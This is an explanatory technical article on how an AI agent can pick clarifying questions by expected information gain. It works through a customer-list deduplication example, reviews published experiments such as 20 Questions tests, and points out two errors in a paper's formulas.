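# Choosing clarifying questions by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty about what the user wants

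## How an agent can choose which clarifying question to ask

People often leave details out of their requests, so an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks as well as writing text) has to either guess what the user wants or ask a clarifying question before acting. Each question takes some of the user's time, and some questions reveal far more than others. One family of methods chooses questions using Bayesian experimental design, treating each question as an experiment and the user's answer as the result. The agent lists the specific things the user might mean, predicts how a user with each of those wishes would answer each question it could ask, and asks the question whose answer is expected to leave the least doubt.

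Language models seldom ask clarifying questions unprompted. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised between 60 and 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear ones. When told to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous ones. The models were older ones (including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5), and the instruction was to answer, which may explain part of the gap. An agent that notices an ambiguity still has to decide what to ask about it.

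### A request with eight readings

Suppose a user gives an agent a spreadsheet of customers and writes "remove the duplicate customers from this list". The request leaves three things open. Duplicates might be records that share an email address, or records that share a name and a postal address. The agent could keep the oldest or the newest record in each group of duplicates. It could also merge the other records' fields, such as a phone number missing from the record it keeps, into that record or delete them. These three two-way choices give eight interpretations, meaning readings of the request that are precise enough to act on.

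| Interpretation | Duplicates share | Record to keep | Other records' fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | email | oldest | merge |
| 2 | email | oldest | delete |
| 3 | email | newest | merge |
| 4 | email | newest | delete |
| 5 | name and address | oldest | merge |
| 6 | name and address | oldest | delete |
| 7 | name and address | newest | merge |
| 8 | name and address | newest | delete |

A wrong guess does damage here. If a married couple shares an email address, interpretations 1 to 4 remove one spouse from the list, while interpretations 5 to 8 keep both.

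The agent's interpretation set is the list of interpretations it is currently considering, and its belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to them. In the example, every interpretation starts with a probability of one in eight. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a belief, in bits. When the interpretations are equally likely, entropy is the number of times the agent would have to halve the list to reach one, so eight interpretations have 3 bits, four have 2, and one has 0. For the same list, entropy is lower when the probabilities are uneven. An agent that is 90% sure of interpretation 1 has little left to find out, even with the other seven still on the list.

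The agent might consider four candidate questions:

- A: "Are two records duplicates when the email matches, or when the name and address match?"
- B: "Do you want me to match by email, keep the oldest record and merge the other records' fields into it?"
- C: "Should I keep the oldest record or the newest, and should I merge the other records' fields into it or delete them?"
- D: "Is this list for a newsletter?"

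Either answer to question A rules out half the list. Question B describes only interpretation 1, so a "yes" would identify what the user wants, but seven users in eight would say "no" and leave the agent with seven interpretations. Question C combines two questions, so it has four possible answers. Each answer leaves two interpretations, but the question takes the user a little more effort to answer.

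Suppose that half of users want the list for a newsletter, whichever interpretation they hold. Then the answer to question D would not change the agent's belief about the interpretation, though the question is tempting because it sounds sensible and the agent has no idea what the user will say. To notice this, the agent needs an answer model, which is its prediction of how a user holding a given interpretation would answer. The answer model gives one certain answer per interpretation for questions A, B and C, but even odds under every interpretation for D.

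### The loop

The method repeats a short cycle:

1. The agent generates a set of interpretations that fit the request and any answers so far.
2. It proposes several candidate questions.
3. For each candidate question and each interpretation, it uses the answer model to simulate the user's answer.
4. It scores each candidate by expected information gain, the average fall in entropy that the answer should bring.
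5. It asks the user the question with the highest score.
6. It updates the belief with the real answer, and starts again or acts.

If the agent in the example asks question A and the user replies that matching emails make a duplicate, the agent rules out interpretations 5 to 8. Researchers call this step filtering. Question C now has a different answer for each of the four remaining interpretations, so the agent needs only one more turn to identify the right one.

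*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for every step the agent performs in the cycle. In the main experiment, the model tries to produce at least 15 interpretations and 15 candidate questions each turn, which requires about 225 simulated answers before the user sees a question. This much computation makes sense only if the user's attention is the scarce resource. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption explicit by treating the effort of choosing a question as negligible compared with the effort of getting an answer.

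Kobalczyk and colleagues' method has the model produce a sample of actual solutions, such as several programs that all satisfy a vague specification, and then checks how each question would divide them. They suggest this works better than direct prompting, which simply asks the model for a good question, because models are better at writing solutions than at reasoning about which solutions they might have written. This may be because their training text contains few clarifying questions. The explanation is a hypothesis, and it could weaken as models get better at asking questions.

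Later systems keep this cycle but change parts of it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the prompt for new questions includes the interpretations and their current probabilities. The agent also estimates the reward from acting immediately, so it can compare asking a question with proceeding with the task. *CLAIM* (2026) measures uncertainty over final answers. Several language models answer the user's query before and after a simulated clarification, and the system groups the answers by meaning. It then chooses the question after which the answers disagree least.

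### Ambiguity and inability

An agent can be unsure what to do for a reason the user can't help with. Suppose the user had fully specified interpretation 3, but the agent's script still failed because it couldn't handle stray characters in the email column. The agent would be stuck even though the request was clear, so asking what the user meant would waste a turn.

Kobalczyk and colleagues formally distinguish task ambiguity from model uncertainty. They call a task ambiguous when every solution the user would accept meets the stated requirements, but so do some solutions the user would reject. Ambiguity in this sense depends on the request and the user, not on the model. Model uncertainty is the spread of a particular model's outputs, which can be wide even for a clear request because the model is inventing facts or the problem is too hard for it. The two are harder to separate in practice,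 since they also report that further questions can sometimes improve a model's solutions to unambiguous problems.

A single confidence figure mixes uncertainty about which action to take with uncertainty about what the user wants. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that reports low confidence. If the agent is unsure because many products are similar, it should proceed with care, but if the user has asked for a shirt without naming a colour or size, it should ask. Matsnev has the model report both its confidence in its next action and how incomplete the request seems at every step, and the agent asks when the second number crosses a threshold. He tested this in simulated shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified. In the household tasks, the two-number version improved the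 F1 score, which penalises both needless questions and missed ambiguities, by 73% on average over a version with one confidence figure. The model still estimates both numbers itself, and Matsnev acknowledges that agents tend towards overconfidence.

Weaker models have trouble telling apart the causes of their uncertainty. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes lack of ability, missing documents and ambiguity, and reports that less capable models tend to attribute their uncertainty to the query and ask the user for clarification. The scoring loop does not prevent this mistake, because if an agent lists eight interpretations of a clear request, the loop will still pick the best question about them.

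### Where the idea comes from

The score is much older than language models. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) applied Claude Shannon's measure of information to experiments, starting from a probability distribution that describes the experimenter's prior beliefs. He was considering experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

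MacKay (1992) applied the same idea to machine learning, where a learner can need less data if it chooses which measurements to take. He pointed out that a design based on Shannon information does not depend on the losses attached to any later decision. An agent can therefore score its questions without knowing how harmful a mistake would be, but the scores also ignore differences in harm. In the customer list, entropy treats uncertainty about merging or deleting fields the same as uncertainty about which record to keep, even if a mistake about only one of them would lose data the user needs. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* also warns in its abstract that all its criteria assume a correct hypothesis space, and that this may be their main weakness. For a clarifying agent, this means assuming that what the user wants is somewhere on its list of possibilities.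 The assumption would fail if the user wanted to match customers by phone number and the list did not include that option.

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied a related idea to clarifying questions in ordinary language. They collected about 77,000 posts from the StackExchange help forums, each with a clarifying question from a reader and the answer to it, and trained neural networks to rank possible questions for a new post. They scored each question by its expected value of perfect information, which measures usefulness instead of entropy. To calculate it, they multiplied the probability of each possible answer by how useful the post would be with that answer added, then summed the results. In their opening example, someone needs help with settings on the Ubuntu operating system, and a good question is which version they run. Asking who made their wifi card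 is worse because the answer is unlikely to help. Asking whether they run one exact release and kernel on one exact processor type is also worse, because a "no" would give little information.

Rao and Daumé also asked experts to choose the best of ten questions for each of 500 posts. Agreement between pairs of experts on the single best question was low (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), but it rose to 0.87 when one expert's favourite only had to be acceptable to the other. A post usually has several reasonable questions, so a method can do well without finding the best one.

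Their system needed thousands of recorded exchanges for training. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) removed that requirement by having GPT-4 propose the questions and judge which answers fit which interpretation. In each of 150 shopping tasks, the agent used yes/no questions to find which of ten products of the same type a simulated shopper wanted. Each turn, GPT-4 proposed eight questions, and the method picked the one with the lowest expected entropy over the products after the answer. After three questions, it found the right product more often than direct prompting did after four. The setting was easy, with ten known possibilities and a shopper simulated by GPT-4 with a definite target.

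### The 20 Questions test

Most of the evidence on scored questions comes from 20 Questions, a game in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking up to 20 questions. Choudhury and colleagues (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) use three sets of 100 hidden targets, one each of animals, celebrities and things. Each set mixes common and obscure items. The animal set was generated by OpenAI's o3 model, and the other two come from earlier research on the game by Zhang and colleagues.

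The questioning model receives only the target's category, which is one of three. It never sees the list, so its interpretation set contains only the possible targets it can generate itself. This makes the test considerably harder than the ten-product shop. A second language model simulates the user. It receives the target and answers one question at a time, without seeing the earlier exchanges or the questioner's prompts. In some runs the simulator is a copy of the questioning model, and in others it is a different model, whose answers the questioner may predict less well.

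After every turn, the experimenters extract the questioner's best guess and compare it with the target, ignoring capital letters and allowing for alternative names. They keep these guesses out of the conversation so that they cannot influence the next question. The questioner can also make a guess itself, but a wrong one uses up one of its 20 questions. The main result is the percentage of targets the model has identified after 20 turns. With 100 targets per set, each percentage has a standard error of up to 5 points, so small differences between methods mean little. The gap to direct prompting was much larger, averaging 37 points across the sets and models. All the models were from 2024.

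The game is a reasonable stand-in for clarification in that the user has something definite in mind, the agent can learn about it only by asking, and success can be checked objectively. Twenty questions that each halve the remaining possibilities could separate about a million items, so a skilled questioner has questions to spare, and poor questioning is soon noticeable.

Real requests are less clear-cut than the game. Whether an animal has feathers is a settled fact, but a user cleaning a customer list may never have considered whether to merge the fields and may make up an answer on the spot. Choudhury and colleagues say that many practical tasks have more abstract targets and less predictable answers, so they ran a second experiment on film tastes. In it, each simulated user has a paragraph of preferences, and the agent may ask five multiple-choice questions. People also give wrong answers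 or say that they do not know. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat such replies as random noise and leave them out of their model for simplicity. The game also allows twenty questions without penalty, but someone who wants a spreadsheet tidied may lose patience after two.

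## Computing the expected information gain of a question

A question's score depends only on the agent's belief and the answer model's probabilities. For the customer list, the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

### Two forms of the score

The entropy of a belief is the sum of −p × log₂ p over its probabilities. Each of the eight interpretations has probability 1/8 and contributes 3/8 of a bit, so the entropy is 3 bits.

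When the user answers, the agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each interpretation by the probability that a user holding it would give that answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The information gain from the answer is the fall in entropy that follows. The agent has to choose its question before it sees the answer, so it averages the gain over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) defines the score in the same way:

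> expected information gain = entropy of the belief − average entropy of the belief after the answer

Question B describes interpretation 1 and asks whether it is right. A "yes" gains all 3 bits but has a probability of only 1/8. A "no" leaves seven interpretations, or 2.807 bits of uncertainty, so it gains 0.193 bits. The average gain, weighted by probability, is 0.544 bits.

A single answer can leave the agent less certain than before, but the expected gain is never negative, though it can be zero. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of interpretation 1 and thinks the other seven equally likely. Its belief then has 0.75 bits of entropy, and a "no" to question B would raise that to 2.81. But the chance of a "no" is only 10%, and a "yes" would confirm interpretation 1 and reduce the entropy to zero, so the average entropy after the answer is 0.28 bits.

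The agent can get the same number by measuring its uncertainty about the answer:

> expected information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer once the agent knows the interpretation

The entropy of the answer measures how unsure the agent is about what the user will say. The subtracted term measures how unsure the agent would still be about the answer if it knew what the user wanted. The difference is the uncertainty about the answer that comes from not knowing what the user wants.

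To see why the two forms are equal, consider the interpretation and the answer as a pair. The probability of a pair is the probability of the interpretation times the probability of the answer given that interpretation. It is also the probability of the answer times the probability of the interpretation given that answer. Taking logarithms turns both products into sums, and averaging over all the pairs gives two expressions for the same entropy. Writing H for entropy and a vertical bar for "given":

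> H(interpretation) + average H(answer | interpretation) = H(answer) + average H(interpretation | answer)

Subtracting both averages from each side gives:

> H(interpretation) − average H(interpretation | answer) = H(answer) − average H(answer | interpretation)

The left side is the expected fall in the belief's entropy, and the right side is the same quantity calculated from the answers. For question A, which asks whether duplicates share an email address or a name and postal address, the left side is 3 − 2 and the right side is 1 − 0, so both equal 1 bit.

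Statisticians call this quantity the mutual information between the interpretation and the answer. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives it from how forecasts are scored. Suppose the agent's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true interpretation. The expected information gain is the average improvement in that score after the agent hears the answer. With question A, the probability of the true interpretation rises from 1/8 to 1/4, so the score improves from −3 to −2 in base-2 logarithms.

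### Why even splits are best

Kobalczyk and colleagues simplify the formula with two assumptions. They treat all interpretations as equally likely, because nobody knows the true probabilities and the model's own estimates may be biased. They also assume that each question has exactly one truthful answer under each interpretation. A question then divides the interpretations into groups, one for each answer, and the agent keeps the group that matches the user's reply.

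If there are N interpretations and n of them lead to a particular answer, that answer has a probability of n/N and leaves log₂ n bits of entropy. This gives:

> expected information gain = log₂ N − the sum over answers of (n/N) × log₂ n

If what the user wants fully determines their answer to a question, the question's expected information gain equals the entropy of the answer, which is the split score. This is because the term normally subtracted, the entropy of the answer given what the user wants, is zero.

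| Question | Interpretations behind each answer | Average entropy left (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: email, or name and address? | 4, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B: is it interpretation 1? | 1, 7 | 2.456 | 0.544 |
| C: which record to keep, and merge or delete? | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 2 |

For a given number of answers, the entropy is highest when every answer is equally likely, so the best question divides the interpretations into equal groups. A yes/no question that splits eight interpretations 7 to 1 gains 0.544 bits. A 6 to 2 split gains 0.811 bits, a 5 to 3 split gains 0.954, and an even split gains 1. An agent therefore loses little by asking a question that is only roughly balanced.

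### Questions with many answers

Question C gains the most because it has four possible answers. The gain cannot exceed the entropy of the answer, and an answer with n possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ n bits. A yes/no question can therefore gain at most 1 bit, and a question with four possible answers can gain at most 2 bits. Separating eight equally likely interpretations takes at least three yes/no questions on average.

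By this measure, the best question would list all eight interpretations and ask the user to pick one, which would gain 3 bits. No other question could gain more, whatever the agent believed beforehand, because a truthful answer would identify the interpretation. But the user would have to read eight procedures that differ only in small details. Kobalczyk and colleagues call such a question neither natural nor user-friendly, and recommend questions that have few answers but still divide the possibilities evenly.

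Their general score subtracts the cost of answering a question from its expected information gain. If costs were measured in bits, the agent should prefer C to A as long as C's cost was less than 1 bit higher. The same condition would decide between C and the list of eight. But it is hard to say how many bits a minute of someone's attention is worth, and Kobalczyk and colleagues gave every question the same cost in their experiments. They suggest that future versions could assign higher costs to long questions or long answers.

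Their programming experiment shows how questions with more possible answers can help. In one version, the agent proposed a test case and asked whether it was correct. In the other, it gave an input and asked what the program should output. The agent worked on 47 problems from APPS, a benchmark of competition-level programming tasks. Before any questions, about 36% of the programs written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, passed the hidden tests. After four questions chosen by expected information gain, 75% passed with the yes/no version and 87% with the open version. On HumanEval, an easier benchmark, the scores were closer, at 82% and 84% respectively. A reference program supplied all the answers, so the experiment could not measure how much harder it would be for a person to work out an output than to say yes or no.

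### Two errors in the published formulas

Anyone implementing this method from Kobalczyk and colleagues' paper should correct two slips, which are also in the version from the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations.

Kobalczyk and colleagues give the largest possible gain from a question with n answers as proportional to log(N/n), where N is the number of interpretations. But log(N/n) is the entropy that remains after an even split, so the gain is log N − log(N/n), which equals log n. With eight interpretations, the printed expression gives 2 bits for a yes/no question, which can gain only 1, and 0 bits for a question that lists all eight, which gains 3. The paper correctly concludes that more answers can bring more information, but its expression implies the opposite because log(N/n) falls as n rises.

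The procedure for estimating the score from a sample of solutions also contains a mistake. It counts how many solutions lead to each answer, then divides these counts by the number of distinct answers, when it should divide by the number of solutions in the sample. For question A, the two "probabilities" come out as 4/2 = 2 each, and the score is −4 bits instead of 1.

The mistake does not affect the ranking of questions that have the same number of distinct answers in the sample, because it rescales and shifts their scores in the same way. It can reverse the ranking of questions that have different numbers of distinct answers. With 20 sampled solutions, a yes/no question that splits them evenly gains 1 bit, while a question that splits them into groups of 18, 1 and 1 gains 0.57 bits. The printed procedure scores these questions at −23.2 and −14.5, so the agent would ask the worse one. A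 variant in the paper's appendix, which weights the solutions by their probabilities, divides by the correct total, so the mistake may be a misprint that did not affect the experiments.

### Uncertain answers

The split score is accurate only when the interpretation determines the answer. The two answers to question D, about the newsletter, are equally likely under every interpretation, so the entropy of the answer is 1 bit, the same as for question A. But knowing the interpretation would not make the answer easier to predict, so the subtracted term is also 1 bit and the gain is zero.

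Choudhury and colleagues give a similar example about film recommendations. People's favourite ice cream flavours vary widely, so an agent that asked about them would be very unsure of the answer, but the answer would reveal nothing about the user's taste in films. In another of their examples, the agent is trying to identify a famous man. With made-up probabilities, the answer to whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has 0.89 bits of entropy, but 0.88 bits would remain even if the agent knew who he was. The answer to whether he is European has 0.97 bits, of which only 0.17 would remain. The expected information gain is therefore 0.01 bits for the music question and 0.80 bits for the Europe question, though their answers are about equally hard to predict.

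The split score for question D depends on how the agent chooses a single answer for each of the eight interpretations. If it predicts "yes" for all eight, the score is zero, which happens to be correct because the question is worthless. If it picks answers at random, it may predict four "yes" and four "no", which gives D the highest score a yes/no question can get.

Smaller amounts of noise can also change which question is best. Suppose that one user in ten misunderstands question A and gives the wrong answer. Each answer still has an overall probability of one half, so the answer's entropy remains 1 bit. But even if the agent knew the correct interpretation, the user would have a 90% chance of giving the right answer and a 10% chance of giving the wrong one, which leaves 0.469 bits of entropy. Subtracting this reduces the expected information gain from 1 bit to 0.531 bits.

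Calculating the information gain from the change in the belief's entropy gives the same result. After the user says that matching emails make a duplicate, interpretations 1 to 4 share a probability of 0.9 and interpretations 5 to 8 share 0.1. This belief has 2.469 bits of entropy, which is 0.531 bits less than the original 3 bits.

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy once the agent knows the interpretation | Expected information gain |
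|---|---|---|---|
| A, no errors | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, 10% errors | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| B, no errors | 0.544 | 0 | 0.544 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If users answer B without error, B's full score is now slightly higher than A's. The split score is still 1 bit for A and 0.544 bits for B, so the two scores rank the questions in opposite orders. The rankings differ once the error rate for A passes about 9.6%.

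The noise matters here because it differs between the questions. If users also answered B wrongly 10% of the time, its gain would fall to 0.253 bits and A would be well ahead again. When the subtracted term is the same for every candidate, leaving it out does not change the ranking. An agent therefore needs some idea of which questions are likely to confuse users, as well as how often users make mistakes in general.

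Kobalczyk and colleagues noted that alternatives to their method might penalise questions whose answers would stay uncertain even if the solution were known. The subtracted term in the expected information gain does this.

Some recent systems still assume fixed answers. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) describes a tool that finds an image from an example and a description of what to change. It asks questions such as whether the background should stay the same, and a model that can process images predicts one answer for each candidate image. This is probably a reasonable approximation, since the image the user wants determines the answers to most of these questions. Other systems allow for uncertain answers. *CA-BED* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how likely each answer is. In *BALAR* (2026), the language model supplies only qualitative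 labels, and ordinary code turns them into probabilities and does the calculations.

### Testing the full score against simpler ones

Choudhury and colleagues measured how much the subtracted term matters in the 20 Questions test by comparing the full score with two simpler versions. One is the entropy of the answer, computed with the same answer probabilities as the full score but without the subtraction. The other is the split score, which assumes a fixed answer for each interpretation. All three versions used the same procedures to propose questions and to discard interpretations that conflicted with earlier answers. The table gives the percentage of targets that OpenAI's GPT-4o identified, with standard errors, and includes direct prompting for comparison.

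| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 93 ± 2.6 | 86 ± 3.5 | 64 ± 4.8 |
| Answer entropy alone | 88 ± 3.3 | 64 ± 4.8 | 49 ± 5.0 |
| Split score | 83 ± 3.8 | 63 ± 4.9 | 40 ± 4.9 |
| Direct prompting | 45 ± 5.0 | 45 ± 5.0 | 34 ± 4.8 |

The 5-point lead over answer entropy on Animals could easily be chance. The 22-point lead on Celebrities is much too large to be chance, and the 15-point lead on Things is a little over twice its standard error. The full score beat answer entropy in all 18 combinations of the six models and three target sets, by an average of 13 points.

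Answer entropy beat the split score by only about 2 points on average, so giving the agent realistic answer probabilities helped little until it also subtracted the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if it knew the target. The split score still did far better than direct prompting in most of the combinations, so even a rough score is useful.

The full score also did better in the film experiment, where it improved recommendations over direct prompting and answer entropy alone did not. Choudhury and colleagues did not try the split score there, because a paragraph about someone's tastes clearly does not determine their answer to every question.

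Choudhury and colleagues also tested having the language model choose the most informative question itself, without the calculation. They gave GPT-4o candidate questions generated by the same procedure, and it identified 70% of the animals, 50% of the celebrities and 42% of the things. These results were better than with direct prompting but well below those of the full method, so proposing good candidates accounted for only part of the improvement. Newer models may be better at choosing.

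### Why the full score needs no extra model calls

The agent can calculate both terms from the probability of each answer under each interpretation. For the entropy of the answer, it averages these probabilities over the interpretations, then calculates the entropy of the result. For the subtracted term, it calculates the entropy under each interpretation, then averages those entropies.

For question A with a 10% error rate, the answer model gives "email" a probability of 0.9 under interpretations 1 to 4 and 0.1 under interpretations 5 to 8. These eight probabilities average 0.5, so the entropy of the answer is 1 bit. If the interpretation is known, the entropy is 0.469 bits. The agent can compute both entropies without calling the language model again, and the arithmetic takes almost no time.

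Playing the whole Animals set with Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, took 2 hours 29 minutes with the full score, 2 hours 31 minutes with the split score and 2 hours 46 minutes with answer entropy, compared with 26 minutes for direct prompting. Most of the extra time goes on generating interpretations and simulating answers, which all three scores require.

The agent must compute the answer probabilities by averaging over the interpretations. If it instead has the language model predict the user's answer directly, the two terms in the subtraction no longer describe the same set of probabilities, so their difference does not measure what the agent expects to learn. Suppose the model assigns "email" a probability of 95%. The entropy of that prediction is 0.286 bits, and subtracting 0.469 would give question A a gain of −0.18 bits, which is impossible because expected information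 gain cannot be negative.

The same problem affects the choice between the two forms of the score. The forms are equal only when both use one consistent set of probabilities for interpretations and answers, which language models do not automatically provide. Generating an interpretation and then an answer that fits it implies different probabilities from generating them in the opposite order. Choudhury and colleagues use the model's probabilities for answers given an interpretation. They also tested the reverse, in which the model predicts an answer and the agent then measures the model's uncertainty about the interpretation. With this version, GPT-4o's success rates fell to 70% on Animals, 55% on Celebrities and 26% on Things, and the Animals run with Qwen took more than 41 hours.

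They attribute the difference in accuracy to the kind of uncertainty the model has to express. For a yes/no question, the model divides probability between only two answers. An interpretation may be a name or a whole paragraph, and the probability a language model assigns to a long piece of text is a poor guide to how likely its meaning is. The difference could reverse when GPT-4o's interpretations are simple and the possible answers are long.

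## Generating the set of candidate interpretations

The eight interpretations of the customer request came from three choices that were easy to spot. Usually the agent has to list the possible interpretations itself, and every score it calculates depends on that list.

### What an interpretation can be

The simplest kind of interpretation is a restated request, such as "match customers by email, keep the oldest record and merge the other records' fields into it". In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) have a model write such interpretations, which they define as precise rewordings that leave only one way to understand a question. A restatement is short enough to show to the user, but it may not resolve the ambiguity. Among their model's mistakes, Saparina and Lapata found interpretations that only paraphrased the question and others that were just remarks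 that it was ambiguous.

An interpretation can also be a finished solution, such as a complete program in the programming experiment by Kobalczyk and colleagues. The agent can run a program to see what it does with a particular input, so it doesn't need a language model to predict the answer to a question about that input. For the customer list, it could run each script on the married couple who share an email address and check whether both spouses remain on the list. But two scripts can look different and do the same thing, so Choudhury and colleagues suggest measuring uncertainty about the code's output rather than the code itself.

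Some requests have no single correct result. In the film experiment, each interpretation is a profile that describes a user's tastes in a paragraph. Profiles overlap, so someone who loves slow dramas and hates horror may fit two of them equally well.

For an agent that uses tools (functions it can call in other software), an interpretation can be the set of arguments it would pass to a function. Suppose a spreadsheet program had a function for removing duplicates, with settings for how to match records, which record to keep, and what to do with the other records' fields. Each of the eight interpretations would then be one combination of settings.

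### Near-identical interpretations

If the agent treats every entry on its list as equally likely, an interpretation that appears in several wordings is counted several times. Suppose the list for the customer request contains interpretation 1 in five wordings and the other seven interpretations once each, making 12 entries. Question B, which asks whether interpretation 1 is right, splits the entries 5 to 7 and scores 0.980 bits instead of 0.544. Question A, about matching by email or by name and address, splits them 8 to 4 and scores 0.918 bits instead of 1. An agent choosing between the two would ask B, although seven users in eight would still answer "no".

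Saparina and Lapata describe a model that had to write database queries for a request to show horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, where the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The model produced five interpretations, but four had the same meaning and differed only in how the query was written. Asking which genres the budget applies to gains 1 bit if the two readings are equally likely, but the question would score only 0.72 bits if the five interpretations were each given equal probability.

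Merging duplicates before scoring solves the problem. Names are easy to compare, and for queries Saparina and Lapata suggest running them and comparing the results. Comparing results can merge too much, since two scripts that clean today's customer list identically may treat next month's differently, which matters if the user plans to reuse the script. Paraphrases are harder to merge because a language model has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For example, it isn't obvious whether "match by email" and "match by email, ignoring capital letters" should count as one interpretation or two.

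### Getting a varied list

One way to generate interpretations is to ask the model repeatedly for a single interpretation, but this tends to produce the same few. Choudhury and colleagues tried it with the celebrities in the 20 Questions test. After two rounds of questions and answers, they drew 200 separate samples, which were concentrated on a handful of names, such as Vincent van Gogh, even though they had prompted the model to think of a diverse pool of people first and to avoid the most famous.

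Sampling several answers from a model can miss valid interpretations of an ambiguous request. Saparina and Lapata had Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, answer each question ten times independently, without telling it that the question might be ambiguous. The ten answers included every valid one for 18.7% of the ambiguous questions about a passage of text, and for none of the 131 ambiguous requests for database queries.

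Asking for the whole list in a single call can give more variety, because the model generates each item with the earlier ones in its context. Choudhury and colleagues also prompt the model to look for features that the user's answers have left open and to vary those. They raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, to 1.3 for the game, but keep it at 1 for film profiles so that the paragraphs stay coherent.

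Kobalczyk and colleagues measured the effect of asking for variety. They collected 330 different questions from the first six turns of their animal-guessing games, then had GPT-3.5-turbo list animals with and without an instruction to make the list diverse and representative. For each list, they calculated the questions' average information score. If the animals are all alike, most questions have the same answer for every animal and score close to zero, so a higher average means a more varied list.

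| Animals in the list | Average score with the instruction | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Ten animals generated with the instruction were about as varied as thirty generated without it. This is useful because a shorter list needs fewer simulated answers. But the score only measures variety, so a list of animals that no player would think of might score as well as a representative one.

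A single call doesn't guarantee good coverage. When Qwen3-4B reasoned about the possible readings of a question and then listed up to five answers, it covered every valid answer for 35.8% of the ambiguous questions about passages. Without reasoning first, it did so for 14.6%, slightly worse than the 17.9% from five independent samples. For database queries, the figure was only 2.3%, even with reasoning first.

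### Checking candidates against earlier answers

New interpretations have to agree with the answers the user has already given, but language models often suggest some that don't. In an example from Choudhury and colleagues, earlier answers had established that the target was male and associated with civil rights or social justice, but GPT-4o-mini's 15 suggestions included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

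These mistakes become more common as the conversation gets longer. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that their filter rejected more animals as the requirements accumulated. This is partly because each answer adds another chance for a mistake. If a suggestion had a 95% chance of respecting each answer independently, 90% of suggestions would respect two answers but only 60% would respect ten. Choudhury and colleagues also suggest that because a good questioner asks about something new each time, the model has to reconcile unrelated facts. They further argue that examples in a prompt mainly help a model recognise a task it has seen in training, and that facts about one user's wishes don't do this.

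Their agent uses the answer model to calculate the probability of each of the user's earlier answers under the suggested interpretation, and rejects the suggestion if any probability is below 0.2. The animal-guessing agent built by Kobalczyk and colleagues has the language model check every requirement twice, and replaces the animals that fail. Checks on programs are more reliable because the agent turns the user's answers into tests and keeps only the programs that pass.

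The threshold can make the agent reject the correct interpretation. If one user in ten misunderstands question A, the reply "email" has a probability of only 0.1 under interpretations 5 to 8, so the agent rejects all four, including the correct one for users who misunderstood. If one user in four misunderstood, the probability would be 0.25 and the reply would rule out nothing.

The meaning of the threshold also depends on how many options a question has. With a yes/no question, a probability below 0.2 means that the model gives the other answer a probability above 0.8. The questions about films had five options, so even a uniform guess would give each one a probability of 0.2. The agent could therefore reject a profile because the model gave slightly higher probabilities to other options.

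Filtering was essential in the 20 Questions test. When the agent used GPT-4o's suggestions without filtering them, it identified 25% of the animals, 52% of the celebrities and 19% of the things, compared with 93%, 86% and 64% for the full method. Across all six models and three target sets, the unfiltered version averaged 27%, slightly below the 30% for direct prompting, so careful scoring gave no overall advantage when the list was full of contradictions. With Qwen2.5-72B, leaving out the filter also increased the time for the Animals set from 2 hours 29 minutes to 3 hours 11 minutes, because the games went on for longer.

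### Carrying interpretations forward

The agent doesn't have to start from nothing after each answer. Choudhury and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. The agent checks the interpretations from the previous turn against the newest answer, since they have already passed the earlier checks.
2. It gives the model the conversation so far, with the latest exchange first, and asks for a varied list of new interpretations.
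3. It checks the new interpretations against all the answers and removes duplicates.
4. If it has fewer than 15, it asks for more and includes the ones it has already found in the prompt. It does this for up to three rounds in total.

The agent aims for fifteen candidate animals, but fewer may fit late in a game. If only one is left, the agent guesses it. The target is five for the film profiles, which are longer and harder to write.

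In the customer example, interpretations 1 to 4 remain after the user chooses to match by email. The model might then add finer distinctions it hadn't considered, such as whether to ignore capitalization in the addresses. Carrying interpretations forward also makes the list more stable, because each one stays until an answer contradicts it. If the agent wrote a new list every turn, the correct interpretation could disappear because the model didn't mention it again.

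### How many interpretations are enough

An agent may need only a few interpretations to rank its questions. Choudhury and colleagues scored five candidate questions on the fifth turn of a game in which the target was the actress Saoirse Ronan. The scores shifted as they added more celebrities to the set, but the five questions ranked in the same order with 10 celebrities as with 85. This result comes from one turn of one game, and questions with closer scores would need a larger set.

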